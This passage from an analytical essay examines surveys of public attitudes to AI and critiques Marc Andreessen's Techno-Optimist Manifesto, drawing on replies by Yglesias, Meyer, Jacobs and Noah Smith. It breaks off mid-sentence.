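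Their other main result is that the combined positive trait had a correlation of only .18 with actually using a technology, which makes use a weak basis for inferring attitudes. The trait mattered more where use was voluntary and where the technology was for pleasure. *Demographics, attitudes, and technology readiness*, which compares surveys from the United States and Chile, also casts doubt on the assumption that people's behaviour follows their attitudes. It reports that education was the most consistent predictor of willingness to adopt new technology.

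The scales are also imperfect measures of technophilia and techno-optimism. All four optimism statements in the short version are about the present, and three of them concern mobility, productivity and control over daily life. Someone could agree with all four and still expect the next century to be terrible. The innovativeness statements are about adopting technology early, being informed about it and using it competently, and Parasuraman and Colby dropped a statement about enjoying the challenge of working out high-tech gadgets. The 1999 optimism scale included a statement about finding new technologies "mentally stimulating", which is closer to enjoyment than to optimism. In the 2012 data, answers to it grouped with answers to the innovativeness statements rather than the optimism ones.

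### Using AI without expecting it to go well

The complaint fits AI better than it fits technology in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Forty-nine percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 24 percent used them daily. Sixteen percent expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be positive, 40 percent negative, and 31 percent equally positive and negative. People were somewhat more hopeful about AI's effect on them personally, with 23 percent expecting it to be positive and 31 percent negative.

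The same people answered both questions, so the totals limit how far chatbot use and optimism can overlap. Even if all of the 16 percent who expected AI to have a mainly positive effect on society used chatbots, another 33 percent of adults would be using them without that expectation. At least two-thirds of users therefore do not expect a mainly positive effect.

The totals can't show how many users expect harm. Since 49 and 40 percent add up to less than 100, the users and the people who expect a negative effect could be entirely different people. But among adults under 30, about 63 percent use chatbots and 48 percent expect AI to harm society, so at least a tenth must be in both groups.

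A direct test would compare the expectations of users with those of non-users. Gottfried and colleagues instead compare age groups, sexes and ethnic groups, and the results conflict. In chapters on the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) reports that adults under 30 are among the heaviest users and the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Asian Americans also use chatbots more than other groups, at 70 percent, but they are often more optimistic, even after allowing for differences in age, sex, income and education. In an earlier survey of 25 countries, heavy internet users were more likely to be enthusiastic about AI, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

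These results are compatible. Young people who use chatbots may be more hopeful than young people who don't, even though young people as a whole are gloomier than their parents. If so, use and optimism are correlated within each age group, and something else makes the young pessimistic. The surveys also can't show whether using AI makes people hopeful or hopeful people are quicker to use it.

### What a worried answer means

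Small changes in a question can change the results a lot. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that used random samples and leaves out polls that anyone could sign up for. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 percent chose good and 55 percent chose harm.

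The positive share is almost four times as large in the second survey, partly because many people take a middle answer when they can. The questions also measure different things, since Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked for a forecast. Someone like Königs's pessimist, who expects a technology to turn out well but sees a serious risk of extinction, could tell Quinnipiac that AI will probably do more good than harm and hint at her pessimism only by telling Pew that she is more concerned than excited.

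Roser's main finding is that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. The ratio has also risen, at least in Pew Research Center's figures, from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Pew found that excitement fell in every age group over those years.

Many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73 percent believe there is a risk. That is probably right, but the answers don't show how large they think the risk is. A person could be somewhat concerned about a chance of one in a thousand or one in three.

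Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey described by The Next Web (2026), 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Experts know more about the technology, but people who expect AI to do good are also more likely to choose a career in it, and many experts gain if it succeeds. The public was more hopeful about medical care, where 44 percent expected good results.

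Respondents may also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". When Pew asked Americans in February 2026 what technology the term first brought to mind, about three in ten mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Two people can therefore give opposite answers because one is thinking of a homework helper and the other of a killer robot, even if they agree about both.

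In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied these differences in meaning by interviewing 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and using software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts. They describe three debates through which people make sense of AI. The first is about how developers make it, either by programming in expert rules or by letting abilities emerge from training at enormous scale. The second is about whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a mind. The third is about how people should use AI, and especially whether to speed up its development or slow it down.

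This helps in reading the polls because a question about excitement or concern mixes the three debates. One person may worry because she sees AI as a mind that could turn against people, and another because he sees it as a tool his employer will use to replace him, and they may want different policies. Anthis and colleagues also warn that people fall back on familiar ways of seeing AI, which makes more nuanced positions hard to promote. But their study was designed to develop a theory and cannot show how common each view is, and its material ends in 2024.

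In response to a separate Pew question in February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, and 2 percent said it was too slow. Only 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, so at least 23 percent of adults thought AI was moving too fast without expecting its effect to be mainly negative.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 19 percent in India and 16 percent in South Korea. No more than three in ten adults in any country were more excited than concerned. IT-Online reports medians of 34 percent more concerned, 42 percent equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent more excited.

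Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* finds in the same data that people in richer countries are more pessimistic. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, since South Korea and Israel are rich and among the least worried.

A 2026 Gallup survey had much more positive results. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in the West. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Five days before Gallup published, Pew had released its own survey of 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). The Gallup and Pew findings can both be true, since a student in Lagos can feel good about a chatbot that helps her study and still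 expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

Another international poll, by the research firm Public First, found that the most common fears included loss of human control over advanced AI, unemployment and misuse. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that many respondents described AI that "takes control".

### Should women be technology optimists?

American women now use chatbots about as much as men do, though men were 11 percentage points ahead two years earlier. Women are also more likely to own a smartwatch (40 percent, compared with 34 percent of men). Yet 33 percent of women expect AI to have a negative effect on their own lives over the next 20 years, and only 17 percent expect a positive one, while men are almost evenly split. Pew finds a similar gender gap among teenagers and AI experts.

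An essay in the online magazine The Argument urged women to be technology optimists because technology "is about liberation". It gave electric bicycles as an example of a technology that makes people more equal, and called for a techno-optimism "focused on human progress". Some readers agreed but thought companies also had to change. One said that Silicon Valley was good at food delivery but slow to improve breast pumps, and that about a third of women over 40 have bladder leaks, which get less attention than hair loss or erectile dysfunction. Another reader, a mother, replied that a good new breast pump already existed and that she was glad of anything that gave her more time with her children. A third, worried about driverless cars and nuclear power, asked whether caution was "feminine" or "simply wise".

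Pew's figures give the first group of readers some support. Thirty-five percent of men say chatbots help their productivity, but only 25 percent of women do. Women may expect less from AI partly because they have got less from it so far. They also use it less often (20 percent use chatbots daily, compared with 27 percent of men), though it isn't clear from the figures whether that is a cause or a result. In either case, the difference in expectations is more than a simple dislike of gadgets. Pointing out that past inventions freed women from drudgery would not answer a woman who accepts this but thinks AI will be different.

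### Pleasure and utopia

Chatbot use is a weak sign of enjoyment. In the February survey, 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, while 25 percent of all adults used them for fun. A worker may use one because it saves time, because her manager expects it, or because she fears falling behind her colleagues. Blut and Wang found that attitudes matter more when use is voluntary, which is a reason not to infer much enthusiasm from use at work.

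Users' answers about benefits also suggest that they find chatbots useful more than they love them. Thirty percent of adults, or about three-fifths of users, said that chatbots helped their productivity. Only 8 percent of adults, or about one user in six, said that chatbots helped their happiness, and most users said chatbots made no difference to it. Users may still enjoy chatbots that don't make them happier.

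Questions about utopia are even rarer. The closest one in Roser's five surveys is from an October 2026 Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, in which 2 percent called AI an "extremely good" thing for society and 17 percent an "extremely bad" one. Even those 2 percent may expect only better medicine and cheaper goods. To find out how enjoyment, optimism and utopianism are related, a survey would have to ask the same people whether they enjoy using AI, whether they expect it to do more good than harm, and whether they expect it to end scarcity or bring about an ideal society.

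## Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) expects technology to make every physical good as cheap as a pencil. He published the essay, which is about 5,200 words long, on 16 October 2023. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe" in it.

Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and later founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. The firm buys shares in young companies and profits if they grow. TIME reported that it backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, so Andreessen stood to gain if companies built AI quickly and governments regulated it lightly. This financial interest is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

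### The essay of June 2023

Andreessen had already made most of his case about AI in a longer essay that June, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He promised every child an infinitely patient tutor and called the development of AI a moral obligation. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

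The essay addresses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen rejects all but the last. On jobs, he argues that machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and that demand creates new work. On inequality, he says that the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everyone, and that anyone could already use a good chatbot for free. He treats the fear that AI will ruin society as mostly a demand for censorship.

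Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. But people can worry about AI without thinking it is alive. A chess program isn't alive, yet it finds the moves that trap its opponent's king, including moves its programmers never thought of. A far more capable system could likewise pursue the wrong target without being alive.

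Andreessen also asks what observation would prove people who worry about AI wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was close. These are good questions for anyone who predicts a catastrophe, but he doesn't name an observation that would prove him wrong either. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he describes its benefits but treats it as a mere program when he discusses its risks. Jacobs makes this criticism even though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

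Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, a concession that Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quoted when recommending the essay. His remedies are to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence against hackers and biological attacks. He thinks a ban is hopeless because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses, and only a totalitarian state could watch every computer. This is true of small models, but the most capable ones need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so a government could restrict them without monitoring personal computers. Andreessen thinks the greatest risk is that China gets ahead, and he wants American companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

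He also questions his opponents' motives, using economists' distinction, drawn from the prohibition of alcohol, between "Baptists", who sincerely believe in a restriction, and "bootleggers", who make money from it. Andreessen counts chief executives who want regulation to keep out competitors as bootleggers, and adds that anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster AI panic is probably one too. Andreessen's own firm owns shares in AI startups, so by that test his arguments against restrictions are open to the same suspicion.

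### Growth, markets and intelligence

The manifesto opens with "We are being lied to." The supposed lies are that technology takes jobs, lowers wages, increases inequality, ruins the environment and threatens the future. A lie is something the speaker believes to be false, and Andreessen gives no evidence that people who make these claims don't believe them. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, also doubts that anyone is telling the public to be angry and bitter about technology.

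Andreessen argues for technology by elimination. Economies can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology. He says that populations are shrinking in rich countries and that resources have "sharp limits", so only technology can keep growth going for ever. He lists "the limits of growth" among his enemies, but he accepts part of the argument in *The Limits to Growth*, the MIT team's 1972 report, and thinks technology can overcome the limits it describes.

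He then claims that "everything good is downstream of growth", which is much harder to defend. Growth helps pay for many good things, but people also have to want them. Postrel, one of his 56 "patron saints", pointed out in 1995 that American slavery was profitable and ended through a war.

Andreessen argues that markets spread the gains from technology. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of the value it produces, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The estimate describes how people divide the gains from a technology, but it doesn't show that every technology produces a net gain after subtracting the harm to people who never bought it. Nordhaus is best known for his work on climate change, which is a harm of this kind, and he wants governments to tax the emissions that cause it.

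Andreessen also thinks that wages follow productivity, so technology must raise them, and that 300 years of history prove it. The long-run record supports him, but Acemoglu and Johnson found that British workers waited more than a century for much of the benefit. Andreessen adds that comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. Comparative advantage is the principle that people can gain by trading even with someone who is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee that their work will pay enough to live on.

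Andreessen's broadest claim is that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. He cites the Green Revolution in farming as the solution to starvation, electric light to darkness, heating to cold, air conditioning to heat, the internet to isolation, and vaccines to pandemics. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replies in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that five of these inventions routinely save lives, while the internet has mostly made life less boring. The other five are impressive, but they don't show that technology will solve every problem, and if a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to solve the problem it created.

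Andreessen gives AI a special place in the manifesto because he believes intelligence "makes everything better". He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will carry human abilities to "unimagined heights". Jacobs had already objected, in his notes on the June essay, that human intelligence also produced weapons. Intelligence makes people better at getting what they want, which is good or bad depending on what they want. With AI, it also matters what the system pursues and who controls it. Andreessen's answer in the manifesto is that people will always be the masters of technology.

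### From an expectation to a membership

Danaher and Königs define a techno-optimist by what the person expects, while Andreessen capitalizes the word and asks people to join, adding that "the water is warm". A podcast episode about the essay, a16z's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, invites listeners into a "Techno-Optimist movement".

Andreessen says the movement's enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has attacked technology and life for sixty years under a dozen names, including "sustainability", "social responsibility", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management", the "Precautionary Principle" and "existential risk". Some of these are policies or movements that a person can sensibly oppose. But existential risk is a possible fact about the world, and whether AI poses a large one doesn't depend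 on how demoralising people find it. Banks, airlines and investors also practise risk management every day.

He then says that people "captured" by these ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of bitterness and rage that leads them to hold mistaken values. If he is right, people who disagree with him need help more than an argument. Some people who worry about AI may well be bitter, but that wouldn't show they are wrong about it, just as Andreessen's investments don't show that he is wrong.

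Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says its supporters come from the left and the right. But he lists socialism and central planning as enemies, and says a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would turn people into "zoo animals". Meyer finds it implausible that techno-optimism is not political, because the direction of society's progress is a political question.

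Edith, the invented pharmacist, shows how much the definition has changed. She has an optimist's expectation that technology will keep doing more good than harm. But if she also wants governments to hold back dangerous AI systems until engineers can control them, she accepts at least three of the ideas on the manifesto's enemies list and doesn't count as a techno-optimist by its definition.

Several early readers supported much of the manifesto but objected to parts of it. Meyer wrote that he was "all for techno-optimism" and craved the abundance that Andreessen described, but thought that ideas such as sustainability and risk management could help people decide how to reach it. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of the manifesto's statements but opposed accelerating a technology that might pose an existential risk. Noah Smith and Vitalik Buterin wrote longer replies that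 kept the label but defined it differently.

Others accepted or rejected the whole essay. The interviewer in Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* said he had yet to find a word he disagreed with. VentureBeat called the essay "defiant and provocative" and read it as a rebuke to people who worry about rapid change. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, described techno-optimism as a religion with prophets. Farrell compared the essay's "We believe" sentences to the Nicene Creed.

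### "Not Utopia, But Close Enough"

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes, "However, we are not Utopians." He draws on the economist Thomas Sowell's distinction between two views of human nature. People with an "unconstrained vision" think the right plan could greatly improve human beings and their societies, while people with a "constrained vision" expect human beings to stay selfish and limited, and look for institutions that work anyway. Andreessen says techno-optimists hold the constrained vision, which he describes as taking people as they are, testing ideas against experience, and improving things gradually.

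His forecasts are hard to reconcile with this modesty. He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of the rich countries and then multiply that use by 1,000. He thinks the world's population could "quite easily" reach 50 billion, and go far beyond that as people settle other planets. He wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". In the June essay, Andreessen had written that if machines replaced all human labour, the result would be "a material utopia", and added, "We should be so lucky." Shin (2023), reporting on that essay, used the word "utopia" in her first sentence about his views. Meyer thinks it is absurd to promise a quality of life in "the stratosphere" while denying being a utopian.

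Andreessen is more utopian about goods than about people. He claims about as strongly as anyone could that technology will end scarcity. But he doesn't quite share the common utopian belief that ending scarcity would also remove every social evil, since he expects people to keep acting from self-interest and thinks abundance will leave them free to choose their own religion and politics. Sowell's distinction is about human nature, so citing it answers only the charge that Andreessen is utopian about people. Andreessen also says the constrained vision requires testing ideas, but it is hard to imagine how his "to infinity" claim could fail a test.

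Andreessen thinks progress depends on what people do, so VentureBeat was close but not quite right when it summarised his view as the belief that technology and free markets will "invariably" improve society. He quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that people have a duty to fight for a better one. For Andreessen, the fight is mostly against people who would slow technology down. Once they are out of the way, he expects markets to guide its development.

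### Whether slowing AI is murder

The manifesto's most notorious claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that if someone dies because other people prevented the AI that would have saved him, his death is "a form of murder". Andreessen's examples of deaths that AI could prevent include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. To reach murder, the argument needs something like these five premises, and he states only the first two:

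1. AI will prevent many deaths.
2. Slowing AI delays this, so some people die who would have lived.
3. Slowing AI doesn't prevent at least as many deaths as it causes.
4. Stopping someone from saving a life is morally much like killing.
5. The people who slow AI know all this, or have no excuse for not knowing it.

AI will plausibly save many lives, and some delays would plausibly lead to deaths. The claim that any delay would do so is too strong, because delaying a system that generates cartoons might not cause any deaths. Meyer asks whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. Few people do, but the same general-purpose model can help a biologist and a screenwriter, so delaying the model delays the biology too.

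Comparing a slowdown in AI to killing is also more defensible than it looks. A man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns comes much closer to murder than a bystander who does nothing. But he would have an excellent excuse if the lifeguard were about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of other swimmers. Whether slowing AI is wrong therefore depends on how many deaths the slowdown would prevent.

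A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion alive. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent every death from every cause, so that each year of delay costs 60 million lives. If a year's delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by *x*, it saves 8 billion × *x* lives on average. The lives saved equal the lives lost when

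*x* = 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075.

Even on this extremely generous estimate of what AI can do, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year, the delay only has to cut the risk by more than one chance in 8,000. Neither figure includes the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

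Andreessen and the people he accuses disagree about whether AI could kill everyone and whether a delay would make it safer. Someone who thinks that it couldn't, or that a delay wouldn't help, will conclude that delay only causes deaths. A delay could even increase the danger by letting a more reckless country get ahead. Andreessen shows that slowing AI is terrible if AI isn't dangerous, which most of his opponents would accept, but he gives them no reason to think that it isn't dangerous.

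By the same standard, developers would be to blame if Andreessen were wrong. A company that raised the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would cause 8 million deaths on average.

Murder also requires a guilty mind. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, delayed approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she thought the evidence of its safety was poor. The drug was later found to cause severe birth defects. If it had been harmless, patients would have waited unnecessarily, but it would still be strange to accuse Kelsey of hurting them on purpose. She was trying to find out whether the drug was safe, and many people who want to slow AI say they want time to find out the same about AI.

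### Yglesias's fallacy

Yglesias had spent part of 2023 drafting an article about what he called "the Techno-Optimist's Fallacy". He kept abandoning it because he couldn't believe anyone really made the mistake, and then Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

The fallacy starts from the true premise that technological progress has been an enormous benefit overall. Yglesias in Slow Boring thinks it is almost certainly the main reason human life has improved. The mistake is to infer that every new technology is good and that none needs limits. Over the previous ten years, for example, drug makers had become far more productive at making and distributing fentanyl, an opioid that kills many of its users. Learning to dry herbs and make matches was good, but cigarettes were not. Ships that could cross the Atlantic were a disaster for the people already living in the Americas.

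Yglesias suspects that most techno-optimists would agree about fentanyl if he pressed them. He objects that Andreessen uses general enthusiasm for progress to support one specific project, the race to build superintelligent AI, without arguing about the specifics. He asks how people would feel if they heard that aliens with advanced technology were landing tomorrow. They would probably be excited and frightened, and they couldn't work out what the aliens intended from the history of vaccines and electric light.

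The charge is slightly unfair to what Andreessen wrote. He never says in the manifesto that every technology is good, and in June he had conceded that many new technologies led to bad outcomes. He had also argued that AI couldn't turn on people because it isn't alive. But that argument fails, and in its place the manifesto offers only technology's general record and a declaration that people will stay in charge. Yglesias is right that this record can't settle the matter.

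### False alarms and over-regulation

One of Yglesias's readers accused him of attacking a straw man, the view that all progress is good. The reader wrote that techno-optimists instead think it is a bad idea to let activists and bureaucrats decide which progress to allow. This argument is better than the one about murder, and most of the evidence for it comes from Andreessen.

The Pessimists Archive, one of Andreessen's patron saints, collects the many false alarms people have raised about technology, including panics over electric lighting and radio. In the June essay, Andreessen recalls predictions that outsourcing would cause mass unemployment in the 2000s and that automation would do so in the 2010s. By late 2019, he writes, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. Both warnings were wrong, so it is reasonable to ask why the next one deserves more belief.

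The archive is a biased sample, though. Jacobs objects that it leaves out people who correctly predicted bad outcomes. In 1974, for example, two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. They were right, and governments later restricted the gases. Even if only one serious warning in fifty is correct, a 2 percent chance of human extinction is worth a lot of effort to avoid.

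Andreessen's best example of over-regulation is nuclear power. He thinks the failure to build it on a large scale was perhaps Western society's most catastrophic mistake in his lifetime. Yglesias largely agrees. In the 1970s, when oil crises and the smoke from coal made nuclear energy especially valuable, activists won heavy rules that made it uneconomic. Some of their leaders disliked the idea of plentiful energy. The biologist Paul Ehrlich compared it to giving "an idiot child a machine gun". Yglesias thinks other countries could have followed France, which gets most of its electricity from reactors, and produced far less pollution.

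This case suggests that officials have a reason to forbid too much. Everyone knows whom to blame when a reactor fails, but the people who die from coal smoke because nobody built the reactor are hard to identify, and few of their families will ever blame a regulator. The same could happen with AI, since nobody will know which patients a delayed medicine would have saved. An optimist could reasonably conclude that people who want a new restriction should have to show that it would do more good than harm.

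But it is possible to show this, and Yglesias points out that the best amount of nuclear regulation is still not zero. Andreessen also mentions a difference between nuclear power and AI without noticing its importance. He writes that although the country didn't build Richard Nixon's proposed 1,000 reactors, "we can now, anytime we decide we want to". Too much caution about nuclear power was a serious mistake, but people can still correct it, whereas if companies lose control of a sufficiently powerful AI, there may be nobody left who can correct that mistake.

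### Effective accelerationism

In the manifesto, Andreessen says he believes in "accelerationism", which he defines as deliberately propelling technological development, but he never uses the phrase "effective accelerationism". The first two names on his list of patron saints are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two of the Twitter accounts that started e/acc in 2022. Guillaume Verdon, a former Google physicist, writes as @BasedBeffJezos. Meyer called the essay an effective-accelerationist manifesto.

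The name e/acc is a joke about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them have concluded that they should work on reducing existential risk from AI. Supporters of e/acc think fear of AI does more harm than the technology. They also think a company selling a useful invention already does more good than most charities, so the best way to help people is to fund such companies and leave them alone. Andreessen makes the same argument when he claims that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1.

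Andreessen credits another patron saint, the British philosopher Nick Land, with the idea of a "techno-capital machine", in which markets and technology drive each other forward. Land sees capitalism as a process with its own direction, which may leave humans behind, but Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us". Verdon and his co-founder were closer to Land's view when they set out their principles in 2022. They argued from physics that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, and said they had no particular loyalty to biological life.

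Andreessen differs greatly from people who would be content for machines to replace humanity. They wouldn't count human extinction as a failure if the machines flourished, while he promises a future with far more people. The two sides can still support the same policies, because both want companies to build AI faster and governments not to interfere.

### The label since 2023

The firm has kept using the word, increasingly alongside arguments about American power and government. In March 2024 it published a conversation between Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (a16z, 2024), and told readers that a better economy and a safer world were possible only if America led. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published that July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to startups.

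On 1 January 2026, Andreessen Horowitz reissued the conversation about the manifesto between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023). The firm has also hosted a debate between Verdon and Buterin about who should control the acceleration of AI. By February it was the largest American venture capital firm by assets under management, according to The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026).

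Andreessen's message in 2026 was much the same as in 2023, though his tone was less combative. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI's long-term effect would be overwhelmingly positive (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*). In a conversation that his firm posted in June, he said that many common fears came from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunities (Malice and Andreessen, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*). The same month, he told Navin Girishankar of the Washington think tank CSIS that many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional, including regulation (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026, *Beyond P(doom)*). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

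A claim Andreessen made in April 2026 is in tension with the argument from false alarms. In June 2023 he mocked people who said of each new machine that "this time is different" and it really would destroy jobs. In Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* (2026), he argues that this time is different for AI itself, and that the current boom is not another passing one. He includes "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, among the developments now producing results. He may be right both times. But the more AI differs from earlier inventions, the less anyone can infer about its dangers from their safe arrival, and many people who fear losing control of AI worry about recursive self-improvement in particular.

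Critics have also examined the firm's investments. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, reviews 18 of them for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against the conduct of AI companies. They include a business that runs fake social media accounts to advertise products, AI companion apps that he links to suicide, and a platform with thousands of models for making deepfakes, 96 percent of them aimed at identifiable women. Johnston picked the most notorious cases from a very large portfolio, so they are weak evidence of what the firm typically invests in. They do show that there can be a market for products that harm people who never agreed to use them. Andreessen's answer to such harms in June 2023 was that if someone identifies a new bad use of AI, "we ban that use".

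## Qualified versions: Noah Smith, Vitalik Buterin and Richard Ngo

Several people who liked much of Andreessen's manifesto still didn't want it to define techno-optimism for them. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, welcomed it as the kind of enthusiasm people needed after the gloomy 2010s. He then wrote his own definition, so that readers would know what he meant when he called himself a techno-optimist.

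### Smith's four kinds of optimism

Smith begins by separating two beliefs. A positive techno-optimist thinks there is a lot of useful technology left to discover, and a normative one thinks new technology will make the world better. (Economists use "positive" for claims about what is the case and "normative" for claims about what is good.) Someone can hold one belief without the other. Smith expects huge advances in autonomous drones, for example, but he thinks armies will be the main users, and he isn't confident that new weapons will improve anyone's life.

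Each belief also has a passive and an active form. A passive optimist expects the good result whatever people do, while an active optimist expects it only if people take the right steps.

| | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Useful discoveries will keep coming anyway | Useful discoveries will keep coming if people make the right choices |
| Normative | New technology will improve life anyway | New technology will improve life if people make the right choices |

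Someone can hold the passive form of one belief and the active form of the other, for example by thinking that discoveries are inevitable but will help only under good policies. Smith leans towards the active form of both, but he thinks that discoveries have probably become more expensive and that technology usually makes life better for most people. MIT Sloan's definition of techno-optimism, in which the benefits are automatic, fits only the passive normative form.

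Smith argues that much remains to be discovered, starting from Andreessen's point that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. He replies that philanthropy is never enough to solve most social problems, and that if inventors keep so little of what they create, too few people will spend their lives in laboratories. Many discoveries that would easily repay their cost therefore have not been made and might never be, so Smith wants governments to spend more on research.

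Smith expects good results from technology because it gives societies more options, and he thinks people should have as much choice as possible. He calls this a moral intuition that he can't prove. The intuition isn't enough by itself, because a society can choose badly for its members. For example, Americans use networked cameras to check on pet rabbits, while the Chinese state uses them to watch its citizens. He therefore also has to believe that, on average and in the long run, societies will use their options in ways that leave individuals freer. He admits that China is a serious challenge to this belief, and that animals have no say in what humanity chooses.

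Smith agrees with Andreessen that degrowth is an enemy of technology, but removes government planning, bureaucracy, monopoly and sustainability from the list of enemies. Governments paid for the Human Genome Project and helped create the internet. A competent bureaucracy could approve a clean project quickly, whereas American law lets opponents delay it in court for years. Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone monopoly, invented the transistor, and Google's large profits paid for much of the basic research behind generative AI.

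Smith defends sustainability by imagining a small band of people who live on fruit. They learn to cook the seeds, eat better for a while, and go hungry when no new trees grow. They could stop cooking the seeds, but Smith thinks it would be better to learn to plant some. This is a fair analogy for how solar power can replace coal, though it depends on people noticing the problem while they still have seeds.

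Smith is less convincing about scientists who refuse to build things such as nuclear weapons or AI. He thinks they lack faith in society, because an inventor who holds back decides which options everyone else has. But an inventor who goes ahead can also take the decision away from everyone else. If one company builds an AI system that escapes human control, society never gets to choose whether to accept the risk, and may have no choices left afterwards. Smith's strong belief in collective choice is a reason to want voters and governments to decide before the company acts.

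### Would a pessimist sign it?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, says he is "definitely no techno-optimist", yet he agreed with both of Smith's active statements. He concluded that they were "little more than a framing exercise" and rewrote them in the voice of a cranky pessimist. In that voice, he wrote that public funding for basic research has been falling for years and will probably get worse before it gets better. He also wrote that everyone should become a Luddite, because Luddites want policies that spread the gains from technology, and technology will improve the world only if people change the policies that protect the technology elite.

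Karpf thinks that whether someone is an optimist or a pessimist matters much less than whether they are a pragmatist, who looks for policies that work, or an ideologue, who expects technology and markets to deliver if regulators and critics stay out of the way. He considers Smith a pragmatist who hasn't admitted it yet. He sees Andreessen's optimism as a political project to protect investors and entrepreneurs from democratic control, and therefore not as passive.

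One way to test Karpf's charge is to look for a forecast that would separate him from Smith. Both expect technology to help if governments choose the right policies, but that statement leaves out how likely governments are to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both men think a good future has a 90 percent chance with the right policies and a 30 percent chance without them. If Smith thinks governments have a 70 percent chance of getting the policies right, he gives a good future a probability of

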